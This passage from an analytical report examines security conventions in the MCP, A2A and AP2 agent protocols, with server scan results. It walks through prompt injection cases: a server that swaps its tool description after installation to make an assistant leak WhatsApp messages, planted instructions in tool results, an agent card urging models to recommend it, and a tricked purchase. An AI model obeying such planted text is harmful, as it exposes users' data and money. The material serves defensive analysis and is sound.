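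A shared SDK could reduce that risk by starting only programs on an approved list. This would block homemade servers until their users added them to the list. The list would also have to name individual servers, because many run through general-purpose software such as Python, and approving Python would approve every Python program. Someone would have to maintain the list for tens of thousands of servers.

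The maintainers chose to strengthen consent. If a host offers one-click installation of local servers, it must show the exact command in full, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. Sandboxing is only recommended. The approval step helps someone installing an unfamiliar server, but it does less for an application that starts servers automatically from settings it received elsewhere, because there may be no installation screen and no user to ask.

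The exposure figure of 200,000 is an estimate. According to flyingpenguin, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. That is less than 4 percent of the estimate, and neither figure measures break-ins. flyingpenguin calls the estimated 200,000 servers "exposed", while MCPProxy (2026), whose product is a gateway for MCP traffic, describes them as "reachable or installable through public channels", which could include software that nobody has installed.

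The explanation with the most direct evidence is that stdio's design stayed because Anthropic thought it was a good design, since the company defended it on its merits. A company may also find merits in a design that would be hard to change, so this defense doesn't rule out compatibility as a motive. Neglect is a poor explanation, because the Model Context Protocol project has a security group that lists stdio process isolation among the matters it shares with the group responsible for transports.

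### Tool descriptions in the model's context

Tool descriptions are written in ordinary language, so a model can use a tool that the model's developers had never heard of. This helped MCP spread quickly, since a developer could write a sentence such as "Returns the user's appointments for a given date" and expect it to work with any capable model. Anyone who writes a server can also use these descriptions to put text into the model's context.

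The July revision relies on this at least as much as earlier versions did. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) suggests that a shop's server use the tool description to tell the model how long a shopping basket lasts. It also recommends listing tools in a fixed order, which reduces the computation needed to process the same descriptions repeatedly.

Clients must treat annotations, which label a tool's behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can follow this rule by ignoring a label such as "read-only" and asking the user for approval anyway. But it can't ignore the tool's description, because the model needs the description to decide when to use the tool.

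Approving a server once isn't enough either, because its list of tools may change. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that also had access to WhatsApp. The server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the server's second use. The assistant then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages, even though the WhatsApp server was legitimate.

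The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain in a March post on tool annotations why checking servers one by one misses this kind of danger. One tool may read private data, another may read text from strangers, and a third may send data out. Each may be acceptable alone, but an agent with all three could be tricked into leaking the data. The maintainers therefore call risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". They point out that an agent that can run code without restriction is in danger whether or not it got that ability through MCP. In their view, what MCP adds is an easy way to combine tools.

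Stronger agents can carry out longer chains of actions, including harmful ones, but they may also be more likely to recognize a planted instruction.

Removing tool descriptions would break every tool, and there is no obvious replacement for them. A developer could limit its model to tools it had tested in advance, but then the model couldn't use new ones, and using new tools is much of the reason for having a shared protocol. This convention doesn't meet the test for lock-in, because nobody has a better alternative that users are failing to adopt.

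Digital signatures could, however, protect descriptions from unannounced changes. Cybopsec Research's unreviewed draft *Secure Model Context Protocol* (2026) criticizes MCP for letting tool definitions change without a guarantee of integrity. Its proposed replacement shows how much a thorough redesign might break. The replacement uses a different main transport, on which client and server must both prove their identity with certificates, and its developers call it "backward-incompatible". Existing servers would need new code or a translator to use it.

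The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are considering smaller steps. The MCP security group's scope includes signed statements of a server's identity, and in spring 2026 the project had a draft proposal for labels describing trust and sensitivity. For now, unfinished work explains the lack of integrity checks at least as well as lock-in does. A signature proves only who wrote a description and that nobody has altered it since, so a developer can still sign a dishonest description.

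### Consent at the host's discretion

MCP's first specification left user consent to the host, and the July revision still does. The maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that hosts ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, but they don't prescribe how users and tools should interact.

This let the developer of a chat application ask before every call, while the developer of an overnight data-processing system could ask once at the start. Asking each time was practical when an assistant made three calls in a conversation. When an agent makes hundreds of calls while its user is away, stopping at each one removes most of the benefit, and the user may start approving requests without reading them. If the agent never stops, a mistaken or manipulated action can go through before anyone sees it.

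Requiring confirmation for every call would break unattended agents, and servers couldn't enforce it because they can't check whether the user agreed to a request. A server can send the user a question in the middle of a task, but the reply comes back through the client, so the server can't verify that the client asked a person. For more certainty, the server can send the user to a separate web page, but this adds another interruption.

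MCP therefore seems to leave consent to the host by design, because the way it divides the work means that only the host is connected to the user, the model and all the servers. Neglect may still explain why a particular host requests consent badly or not at all. If the maintainers tried to impose one consent process now, compatibility would be a major obstacle, because people have built products around very different levels of supervision.

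### What the NSA attributes to the protocol

The NSA's guidance separates some of these problems by who could fix them. Its overall judgment that "MCP's rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model" closely matches the early steps of the entrenchment objection. The guidance compares MCP with early web protocols, whose flexible designs gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely.

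| Subject | Attributed to the protocol | Attributed to implementers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It doesn't define how a session relates to an identity, and has no way to exchange role-based permissions at the start | Many omit authentication, and others often fail to separate permission to read data from permission to change it |
| Approval | By its own documentation, it can't enforce its security principles | Some hosts can't record approvals, and trusted servers can often change without a new one |
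| Tokens | It recommends expiry and replacement but doesn't require them | They often treat token-based access as optional |
| Isolation | It offers no way to keep services separate | They deploy servers quickly and later reuse them for sensitive work |
| Logs | It gives only basic guidance | Many keep no logs or very limited ones |

When a protocol makes a protection optional, developers can easily leave it out. The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends heavily on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It also says that developers can't solve these problems by patching individual interfaces, and calls for changes from the design of the protocol and agents through to the monitoring of running systems.

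The guidance appeared two months before the July revision, so some of it is out of date. Sessions no longer exist, so there is no need to connect them to an identity. A server may now show each caller only the tools that caller's permissions allow. This partly addresses the complaint about roles, although the server's developer must still define the permissions.

The NSA's position on local servers is more favorable to stdio than OX's report might suggest. It prefers a local server for private data because less information leaves the machine. But it also treats every tool execution as potentially dangerous and recommends sandboxes that block access to unnecessary files and networks, restrictions the stdio transport does not provide.

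The guidance also cites MCP's own documentation to show that developers no longer maintain many popular servers, some of which handle files, databases or web browsing. A stricter specification wouldn't fix unmaintained servers. The NSA advises organizations to choose supported projects, keep an inventory and scan their networks for servers that shouldn't be there.

### Gateways that check every call

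Companies that can't wait for safer servers can put a gateway in front of them. A gateway is a program that stands between an organization's agents and its MCP servers and applies the organization's rules to each request. A typical call works like this:

1. An employee's assistant sends its request to the gateway instead of directly to the server.
2. The gateway checks the token to establish which employee and assistant the request comes from.
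3. It looks up whether that assistant may use the requested tool.
4. It forwards the call, blocks it or holds it until a person approves.
5. It records the decision and may inspect the server's answer before passing it on.

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that platform teams used to have difficulty judging an individual call made by an agent for a user, because some of the necessary context was in the session. Since July, each request has had to include the tool's name in its header, the part of a web message that intermediate machines can read easily. The Model Context Protocol maintainers presented this as a way for gateways to authorize calls without parsing the whole message.

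The tool name in a header may not give a gateway all the information it needs. For example, "send_email" doesn't identify the recipient. Servers can request that clients copy selected arguments into headers too, but the maintainers advise against including passwords or personal data, because other machines along the way can read the headers. A gateway that needs to check sensitive details therefore still has to open the message.

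A request caused by prompt injection still carries a valid token, so the gateway can stop it only if the request breaks a company rule or its content looks suspicious. The NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and immature, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

Gateways also cover only the traffic sent through them. A host on an employee's laptop could start a local server without contacting the gateway, so the company needs a separate control over which programs the host may start.

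### Registries that pin tool definitions

Public registries are catalogs that help people find servers, but a listed server isn't necessarily safe. In its account of OX's research, MCPProxy writes that "nine out of eleven accept poisoned packages", referring to the channels through which people get MCP software. A company can keep its own registry, containing only servers that its staff have reviewed.

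Such a registry can also pin tool definitions, which means fixing the approved version so that later changes don't take effect unnoticed:

1. A reviewer reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs.
2. The registry stores a hash of this text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. Whenever the server sends its definitions again, the gateway or host calculates the hash and compares it with the stored one.
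4. If they differ, the tool stays unavailable until someone reviews the new version.

Pinning would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. It wouldn't catch a description that was harmful from the start if the reviewer missed the problem. An update can also change how a tool's program behaves while leaving its description the same. Pinning doesn't cover a tool's results either, since they are meant to change, so a pinned calendar tool can still return an invitation that contains a planted instruction.

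Reviewing changes also takes time. When a developer corrects a spelling mistake or clarifies a description, every customer that pins the tool has to approve it again. If this happens often, reviewers may start accepting changes automatically, which greatly weakens the protection.

### Company-managed authorization

In ordinary MCP use, each employee decides which servers to connect to an assistant. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves this decision to the employer, but it is an extension, so products can support the core protocol without it.

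In this arrangement, an employee signs in to the assistant with a company account. When the assistant needs to use the calendar server, the company's login service checks whether the employee may connect the assistant to it. If so, the service issues a signed statement, which the assistant exchanges for a token. The employee doesn't have to approve each connection, and an administrator can withdraw everyone's access in one place.

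Replacing personal consent with company policy addresses the risk that individuals may click "allow" without understanding what they are granting. However, an administrator who grants too much can expose everyone at once. Like the OAuth rules, this control doesn't stop prompt injection.

### Whether the layers reduce the pressure for a fix

These controls are practical because a company can install them without first persuading anyone else to change. If an internal server has no login, a gateway that requires one protects the company almost as well as adding a login to the server would, provided the server refuses connections from anywhere else. A sandbox can likewise remove most of a local server's excess rights, whatever the specification requires.

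The same protection can weaken the incentive to abandon an insecure convention. In the earlier worked example, an operator gained 4 by refusing the old version of a protocol, which was worthwhile only when fewer than 40 others still depended on it. If a gateway prevents three-quarters of the harm from the old version, the operator is better off by 3, minus the cost of the gateway. Refusing the old version would then add only 1, so it would be worthwhile only when fewer than 10 others still depended on it.

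An operator is right to buy a gateway, but doing so may keep the old version of the protocol in use longer. Operators without a gateway remain fully exposed to its weaknesses. Large companies can afford gateways more easily than small ones, and they have more influence over the protocol's development. If their own systems are well protected, they have less reason to use that influence to improve security for everyone else. Gateway vendors may also have mixed motives, since weaknesses in the protocol create demand for their products.

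MCP's history gives some evidence in the other direction, because the maintainers have changed the protocol to make outside controls work better. They required headers that gateways can use and adopted company-managed authorization as an official extension. A separate working group is developing interceptors, which are checks that can enforce security decisions while an agent is running. Used this way, outside controls allow protections to be tried out before the maintainers standardize them. The drawback, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, is that the July revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

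A layer can also delay a better solution only if one exists. The protocol could require logins for more servers or signatures on tool definitions, but an organization that relies on a gateway or a private registry may have less reason to ask for either. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so limiting what the agent can reach is one of the few defenses available, and removing those limits wouldn't bring a fix any closer.

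Individuals benefit least from these controls. Someone who installs a local server on a home computer probably has no gateway, reviewer or administrator. Their safety depends on whether the host shows what it is about to run, restricts the server's access and asks for approval again when a tool changes. The developers of a few popular hosts could make all three the default without waiting for another revision of MCP, although some existing servers would stop working until their users granted them more access.

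## Agent-to-agent and payment standards compared

Designers of a new protocol have no existing users to accommodate, so newer protocols can help show which of MCP's weak conventions persist only because of its existing users. Google released two in 2025: A2A in April and, in September, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent buy things for a user. If MCP began with weak security because little was at stake in 2024, A2A should have begun with stronger security, and AP2 with the strongest of the three.

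### How agents find each other in A2A

With A2A, a travel assistant might, for example, pass a booking to an agent run by a hotel chain. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes such an exchange in five stages:

1. The hotel chain publishes an agent card, a file that describes its agent, usually at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The travel assistant downloads the card. It describes the agent's skills in ordinary language and can list the authentication methods the agent accepts. These may include an API key (a password for programs), OAuth, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.
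3. The assistant authenticates with one of these methods and sends its request.
4. The hotel's agent answers immediately or opens a task, which the assistant can follow by its number.
5. The hotel's agent returns the result, such as a booking confirmation.

An agent card has fourteen possible fields, eight of them mandatory. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the fields for authentication and signatures among the six optional ones. According to *A2A Protocol*, an anonymous wiki that quotes the specification, agents in production must use HTTPS and must enforce any authentication their cards declare, so the enforcement rule has no effect on an agent whose card declares none. MCP's OAuth rules likewise apply only to servers that opt in.

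A2A launched with a standard place to state how a caller should log in, which MCP had lacked, but it didn't make logins compulsory. A2A had no existing users when Google launched it in April 2025, so backward compatibility can't explain why logins were optional. This supports the view that authorization is optional in MCP because its designers prefer it that way. However, the two cases aren't fully independent, because both protocols were competing for developers who like an easy start.

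A2A also has no login mechanism of its own. A developer who writes as kt expected to find one in the authentication section, but *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart* reports that the section is nearly empty and points to OAuth and other existing standards. Relying on those standards was probably sensible, because a new login system would have needed years of scrutiny. But two agents can both follow A2A and still have no login method in common.

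The current version is more specific about permissions during a task. If the hotel's agent needs approval for a nonrefundable rate, it can pause the task and request it, and the travel assistant can pass the request to its user. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, stresses that pausing the task does not grant permission. Credentials should travel by a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read a password passed along it. Knowing a task's number should not be enough to read the task. Akamai's researchers warned of the same danger from guessable basket identifiers in MCP.

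### When signed cards arrived

An attacker can copy a trusted agent card and change only the address to which clients send their requests. A2A launched without a way to sign cards. Version 0.3 added a field for signatures in July 2025, and version 1.0 settled how to produce and check them in March 2026, eleven months after launch:

1. The operator puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a set order and no unnecessary spaces, so that two copies with the same content match exactly.
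2. The operator signs this text with a private key and adds the signature to the card, together with a pointer to the matching public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

Signatures matter most when a card comes from a catalog or another intermediary, because a client that downloads it over HTTPS from the hotel's own domain already knows where it came from. In either case, an attacker can write a new card and sign it with a new key, so the client has to decide separately whose keys to trust. Signing is also voluntary. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, operators may sign their cards and clients should verify them.

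### Versions and governance

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, less than three months after announcing it. Anthropic kept MCP for thirteen months before handing it over.

IBM Research released the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), A2A's closest rival, in March 2025 to run its own BeeAI platform. According to *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (martyn, 2026), the ACP team wound down development that August and began contributing its technology to A2A. ACP was presumably easy to abandon because it was only five months old and IBM ran the main platform that used it.

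In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as a safeguard against "platform lock-in", meaning dependence on one company's products. Neutral governance helps with that problem, but it doesn't make an established convention easier to replace.

A2A's maintainers have made breaking changes at least twice. Version 0.3 moved the agent card to a new standard address, and version 1.0 renamed the protocol's operations and task states and changed how a card lists the agent's address. Software that read the old messages needed new code. By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

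Google's developer forum post *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* explains that such upgrades are simple in isolation but difficult when different teams maintain the agents and release them on different schedules. For example, when Solace Agent Mesh, a product for running groups of agents, moved to A2A 0.3, its developers warned in the release notes, *github SolaceLabs/solace-agent-mesh 1.1.0*, that all agents had to run the new version to communicate properly. Such a requirement is practical only within one company's systems.

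The SDKs for version 1.0 therefore include a mode that also handles 0.3. But the JavaScript SDK reached its own 1.0 release four months after the specification, and older cards remain in use. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated count by the catalog APIs.io, lists 421 providers with agent cards. Thirty-six still serve them at the address that version 0.3 abandoned. This looks like neglect rather than lock-in, because an operator can put the same file at both addresses without losing any clients. Of the first fourteen cards that the catalog marks as conformant, ten declare version 0.3 and four version 1.0.

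The catalog's claim that 258 cards conform to version 1.0 is unreliable, because it marks cards down for using a field that version 1.0 requires and checks for a field from the older format instead. Google Cloud's reference documentation also describes the older format, so a developer who wants to follow the current standard can easily find the wrong instructions.

### A scan of deployed A2A agents

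Guirao Aguilera and colleagues appear to have been the first researchers to scan for deployed A2A agents. They checked 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid agent cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The scan couldn't reach agents inside company networks. It also required every mandatory field from version 1.0, so it presumably discarded many cards in the older format. Even allowing generously for both limitations, A2A's public presence is tiny compared with MCP's.

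Two people read all 310 cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. Some of the text could pass for advertising. The card of a cryptocurrency-analysis agent called Einstein includes the statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". A person can ignore this, but a model choosing between agents might treat it as an instruction. Signing the card wouldn't help, because the agent's own operator wrote the sentence.

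MCP's tool descriptions create the same problem. A2A's designers chose the same convention, as they did with optional authentication, even though they had no old software to accommodate. Compatibility is therefore probably not why the convention remains in MCP.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen the cards. They took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of attack they had identified. The best model caught 97.0 percent of the altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the originals. But on 260 invented malicious or suspicious cards, detection rates across nine models ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 percent. Some models also flagged nearly half of the harmless cards from the scan, so an agent relying on them would refuse much legitimate business.

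The human readers judged only the text of the cards, so their labels don't show how many of the 310 agents would accept a request from a stranger. The wiki also reports that the main US database of software vulnerabilities had no entry for A2A in May 2026. That may be only because few people had looked for vulnerabilities, since there were so few public agents to attack.

### How a signed mandate limits a purchase

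AP2 places less trust in agents. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent itself as "a potential attacker" and bases the protocol on mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy.

Suppose a user wants a certain pair of running shoes for less than $150, and the shoes are out of stock. The user can authorize the purchase in advance:

1. The user's shopping agent drafts the limits, which here are the shoes, the maximum price and an expiry time. It includes its own public key, so another program that copies the permission can't use it.
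2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows these limits to the user and obtains a signature. The results are two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
3. When the shoes are back in stock, the merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the item and the price.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this particular purchase, signs them with its own key and ties them to the checkout with a hash.
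5. The credential provider, which could be the user's digital wallet, compares the payment mandate with the user's limits. If it fits, the provider releases a credential with which the agent can pay.
6. The merchant confirms that the checkout is the one it signed and that it meets the limits. The payment processor then makes sure that the credential is for this checkout.

If a malicious web page tricks the agent into ordering a $900 laptop, the order fails the checks in steps 5 and 6. MCP's token checks would let the equivalent request through. AP2 also requires ordinary code to carry out the checks, so nobody can persuade a language model to skip them.

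A mandate limits the damage a deceived agent can do but doesn't prevent the deception. If the user asked for "running shoes" instead of a specific pair, a dishonest shop could steer the agent toward a bad pair for $149. The agent also drafts the limits, so a manipulated agent could request overly broad ones that the user might approve without reading.

Another weak point is repeated use. An agent must not use an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, since it could otherwise buy the shoes several times. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and the designers distrust the agent. The credential provider seems better placed to enforce the rule because it handles the payment requests.

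AP2 doesn't establish who operates an agent either. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* dates the protocol's launch to September 16, 2025. Eco explains elsewhere that a separate standard, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, covers identity by adding a signed statement to the agent's web requests. Eco describes the two standards as complementary. A merchant could use Visa's to recognize the agent and AP2 to check what the user allowed it to buy.

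AP2 has already been redesigned. Originally, an Intent Mandate recorded the conditions for a future purchase, and a Cart Mandate recorded approval of specific items. Version 0.2, released by May 2026, replaced them with the open and closed mandates. Each mandate now carries a version number that the recipient must match exactly, so a merchant can't confuse an old format with a new one.

### The three standards side by side

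| | MCP | A2A | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2024 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Authentication at launch | None specified | Agents can declare accepted methods, but need not | Signed mandates |
| Permission model at launch | The host handles consent | Each agent's operator decides | The user signs conditions or approves a specific cart |
| Later breaking changes | New web transport (2025), removal of sessions and the handshake (2026) | New card address (2025), new message format (2026) | New types of mandate (by May 2026) |
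| Evidence of use | Over 400 million SDK downloads a month, over 70,000 potential servers | 310 valid public cards in a scan, over 150 supporting organizations | Over 60 supporting organizations |

The prediction that later or riskier standards would start with stronger security is only partly right. AP2 is far stricter than MCP was at launch, but A2A improved on MCP mainly by giving agents a place to declare a login requirement. All three have changed in ways that broke existing software, which suggests that revising the text of a young standard isn't especially hard.

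### Other explanations for the differences

A2A and AP2 are the most useful pair to compare because Google released them only five months apart. The company can't have learned enough in that time to explain the whole difference in their security. The stakes also differ greatly, since a bad AP2 payment costs money, whereas a failed hotel search over A2A wastes a few minutes. The comparison therefore supports the idea that designers build in stronger security when they can see what is at stake.

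Payments also already have rules about who bears fraud losses. PayPal promotes AP2's mandates as a source of "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants. A merchant that might have to refund a disputed purchase has a direct reason to want proof that the customer approved it, while the operator of an MCP server often has no such reason. The comparison therefore can't show whether AP2 is stricter because the possible losses are larger or because the rules assign liability for them. If liability is the reason, designers of other agent protocols might not make them stricter just because agents become more dangerous.

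A2A's better initial provision for logins has two possible explanations. Its designers had four months of MCP to learn from when they made the first commit to their code repository on March 25, 2025, the day before MCP's first OAuth rules came out. But A2A was also meant from the start for agents that belong to different companies and communicate over the web, whereas MCP began with local programs. A2A might therefore have had this advantage even if its designers had ignored MCP.

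Adoption figures can't settle whether strictness discourages adoption. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 60 supporters for AP2 in April 2026, and Eco gives the same figure for AP2's launch seven months earlier. Both figures count organizations that back the standard, not purchases made with it. If few agents use AP2, the reason could be that merchants find signed mandates burdensome or that shoppers don't want software to spend their money. Neither explanation would show whether developers would have rejected MCP in 2024 if it had required a login for remote servers.

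## What scans of deployed servers show

Only measurement can show whether deployed servers follow MCP's written standard. Since 2025, researchers have searched for servers and checked their protections. The reported share of servers lacking some protection ranges from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. The servers probably differ less than this range suggests, because each study found them in a different way and counted something different.

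### How many servers outsiders can reach

Marketplaces list many servers that don't work. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces in the summer of 2025 and discarded just over half as placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code. API Evangelist, a site that tracks web services, lists 3,060 providers with some MCP material, but only 672 publish a server that anyone can reach.

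For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues looked for live servers by searching Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, for text typical of MCP. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one MCP's opening handshake, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these at random and found that only one was not an MCP server.

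*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries and public logs of web certificates, and confirmed 640 different servers in four runs between July 15 and July 24, 2026. It also cites a May 2026 search of Censys, a third such search engine, that returned about 21,000 addresses. Outsiders can therefore probably reach between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of servers, well below the 70,000 "potential" servers counted in February. None of these searches covers local servers or those inside company networks.

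Zhou and colleagues recognized servers by the handshake, as did Padilla. The maintainers removed the handshake from the standard four days after Padilla's last run. Anyone who repeats these scans unchanged will miss servers that accept only the new version, which will make the population look older than it is.

### How many require a login

Zhou and colleagues sorted their 7,973 servers by how they identify callers:

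| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

They then looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55 percent therefore includes both harmless tests and serious leaks, and Zhou and colleagues don't estimate the proportion of each.

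A second survey gives a similar figure for a more commercial group of servers. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* relays an analysis that the business-data site Bloomberry (2026) updated in March 2026. Companies that sell to other businesses ran 70 percent of the servers, and 38.7 percent of the servers whose authentication method Bloomberry could determine had none. Amateurs therefore can't account for all the open servers, although a software company may have good reason to leave a server open, for example if the server only searches public documentation.

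Padilla's figure is much higher. He sent hostile inputs to 414 of the servers he studied and found that 380, or 91.8 percent, did not use OAuth. Some of the 380 used fixed tokens or keys instead, though he notes that many of the tokens were predictable or even empty. He also counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to let a caller run commands on the server's machine without a credential. An attacker who finds such a tool can use it without prompt injection or a stolen token.

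For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched servers' source code for risky patterns but did not contact any servers. In August 2026 he downloaded the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers, and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. He found what he calls unauthenticated network exposure, such as a setting that disables authentication or accepts connections from any network, in 9.57 percent of the servers. He checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged 30 correct, which lowers his estimate to 6.83 percent.

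*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports the most favorable result. It found that 53 of 56 reachable servers (94.6 percent) on Smithery, a commercial platform that lists and hosts MCP servers, required a login.

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers found through search engines | 40.55% have no authentication |
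| Bloomberry | Live servers, mostly run by business software companies | 38.7% have no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers that responded to testing | 91.8% don't use OAuth |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 registered servers | 9.57% contain signs of unprotected network access |
| Sohail | 56 reachable servers on one hosting platform | 94.6% require a login |

### Reconciling the percentages

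For every 1,000 servers, Zhou and colleagues found about 405 with no authentication, 290 with a fixed token or key, and 305 with OAuth. The first two groups both lack OAuth and together make up 69.55 percent of servers.

Suppose a researcher can test only servers that respond to a stranger's requests. For simplicity, assume that all 695 servers without OAuth respond, but only one in five of the OAuth servers, or 61, do. Of the 756 servers the researcher tests, 695, or 91.9 percent, lack OAuth. This is almost exactly Padilla's figure, although the servers come from the population that Zhou and colleagues described.

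Padilla selected servers in roughly this way, excluding those that answered his first probe with an authentication error and later those that rejected every test request. The one-in-five rate is an assumption chosen to match his result, so the example shows only that selection could explain the whole difference.

In Padilla's third run, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or 22.8 percent, required no credential to call a tool. A sample that favors open servers can't explain this share, because it is lower than the one Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies may define open servers differently, since a server can show its list of tools to anyone but require a key to call one. Padilla also drew on more sources, which may have led him to a different kind of server.

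Kraishan's figure is low partly because many registered servers run only on the user's machine, where a login would make little sense. In his data, 35.9 percent of version records declare a remote address. If the same proportion of servers were remote, and 40.55 percent of those had no login, remote servers without a login would make up only 14.6 percent of all servers. His scanner also misses some of them, because it looks for code that creates an exposure, and a server whose developer never wrote any login code may contain no such code.

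Zhou and colleagues may have overestimated the share of servers without authentication. They warn that their search can miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many websites. Most of the servers in Sohail's sample were on Cloudflare's, one of the largest such networks. If Zhou and colleagues missed 2,000 servers on platforms like Smithery, and 94.6 percent of those used OAuth while none lacked authentication, adding them would lower the share without authentication from 40.55 to 32.4 percent and raise the OAuth share from 30.45 to 43.3 percent.

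A reasonable estimate is that 30 to 40 percent of remote servers on the public internet have no login. Padilla's 91.8 percent and Kraishan's 9.57 percent are both compatible with that estimate.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

A server can use OAuth and still give an attacker access. Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in the OAuth servers they tested, with at least one in each. However, they tested only 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers, and how they chose them affects what the result means.

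The researchers began with the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration (DCR), because registering by hand with every other server would have taken too long. They removed 387 duplicates and 316 servers behind strict company access controls, along with others that failed to connect or didn't complete a normal login. The remaining 119 had few barriers to strangers, so they were probably less secure than average.

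| Flaw | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Accepts a login without proper use of the client's one-time secret | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the authorization code will go | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Lets someone use the same authorization code twice | 6 |

Of the servers, 115 (96.6 percent) had at least one DCR flaw. This percentage applies to servers selected for supporting DCR, not to OAuth servers in general. Almost none of the tested servers' operators stopped impostors from registering their own return addresses. Seven of the nine vulnerabilities from the study that received entries in the public CVE catalog were of this kind.

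Operators have some reason to leave registration open. If they accepted only return addresses on the user's own machine, desktop assistants could still connect, but web-based assistants would have to arrange access in advance. Many clients also don't yet support CIMD, the replacement for DCR. Open registration is therefore one of the better candidates for lock-in among deployed servers. Zhou and colleagues, who did not ask the operators, instead say that developers choose DCR because it is convenient and ready-made OAuth software includes it.

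The second flaw in the table is harder to excuse because MCP has required clients to use the one-time secret since March 2025. A server could therefore require it without losing any client that follows the rules. A login service shared with older applications outside MCP might have a reason not to require it, but neglect seems more likely for most of the 81 servers. An operator can also add the return address to the approval page without changing the clients.

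OAuth was already hard to implement correctly before MCP adopted it. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 OAuth providers that found 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could get around the one-time secret at 43 percent of the providers that supported it. The rate among the 119 MCP servers was 68 percent, but those servers are too unusual a group to compare fairly with the providers.

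### Platforms that require a login

All 56 Smithery servers that Sohail reached were behind the same gateway, which requires an OAuth token before it passes on any request. Three connections failed, and none of the other 53 servers let an unauthenticated client list its tools. Sohail had sampled Smithery's listings at three levels of popularity, so the result isn't limited to its best-known servers.

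For comparison, he tried 20 servers from the official registry that were hosted elsewhere. Ten required a login, seven were open and three failed to connect. He acknowledges that careful operators may be more likely to choose Smithery. But a gateway that applies the same rule to every server also protects those run by careless operators, so a platform's default can matter more than thousands of individual decisions.

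The 94.6 percent figure shouldn't be generalized to all commercial hosting. Padilla names several popular hosts, including Vercel and Railway, that give a server a public address without themselves requiring authentication. These companies could act as gatekeepers for MCP, as browser makers did for HTTPS, but they haven't yet.

The small comparison group's date is also doubtful. Sohail says he collected the data in June 2025 and describes 29 endpoints as the official registry's complete set of remote servers, but Kraishan found no registry record from before September 2025. June 2026 wouldn't fit well either, because by August 2026 Kraishan's data included 308 servers that declared only the old HTTP+SSE transport. The finding about Smithery doesn't depend on this comparison, but the 50 percent login rate outside Smithery deserves little weight.

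Sohail also found that Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 reachable servers, or 85.5 percent. He calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.736 for hosting concentration. The index adds up the squares of the providers' market shares and equals 1 if a single provider has the whole market. Values above 0.25 count as highly concentrated.

Much of this concentration comes from the sample, since 56 of the 76 servers were on Smithery. If all 56 used Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, then 9 of the other 20 did too. The index for those 20 would be about 0.275, only slightly above the threshold. A platform that hosts many servers can add a login to all of them at once, but an outage or break-in there would affect all of them.

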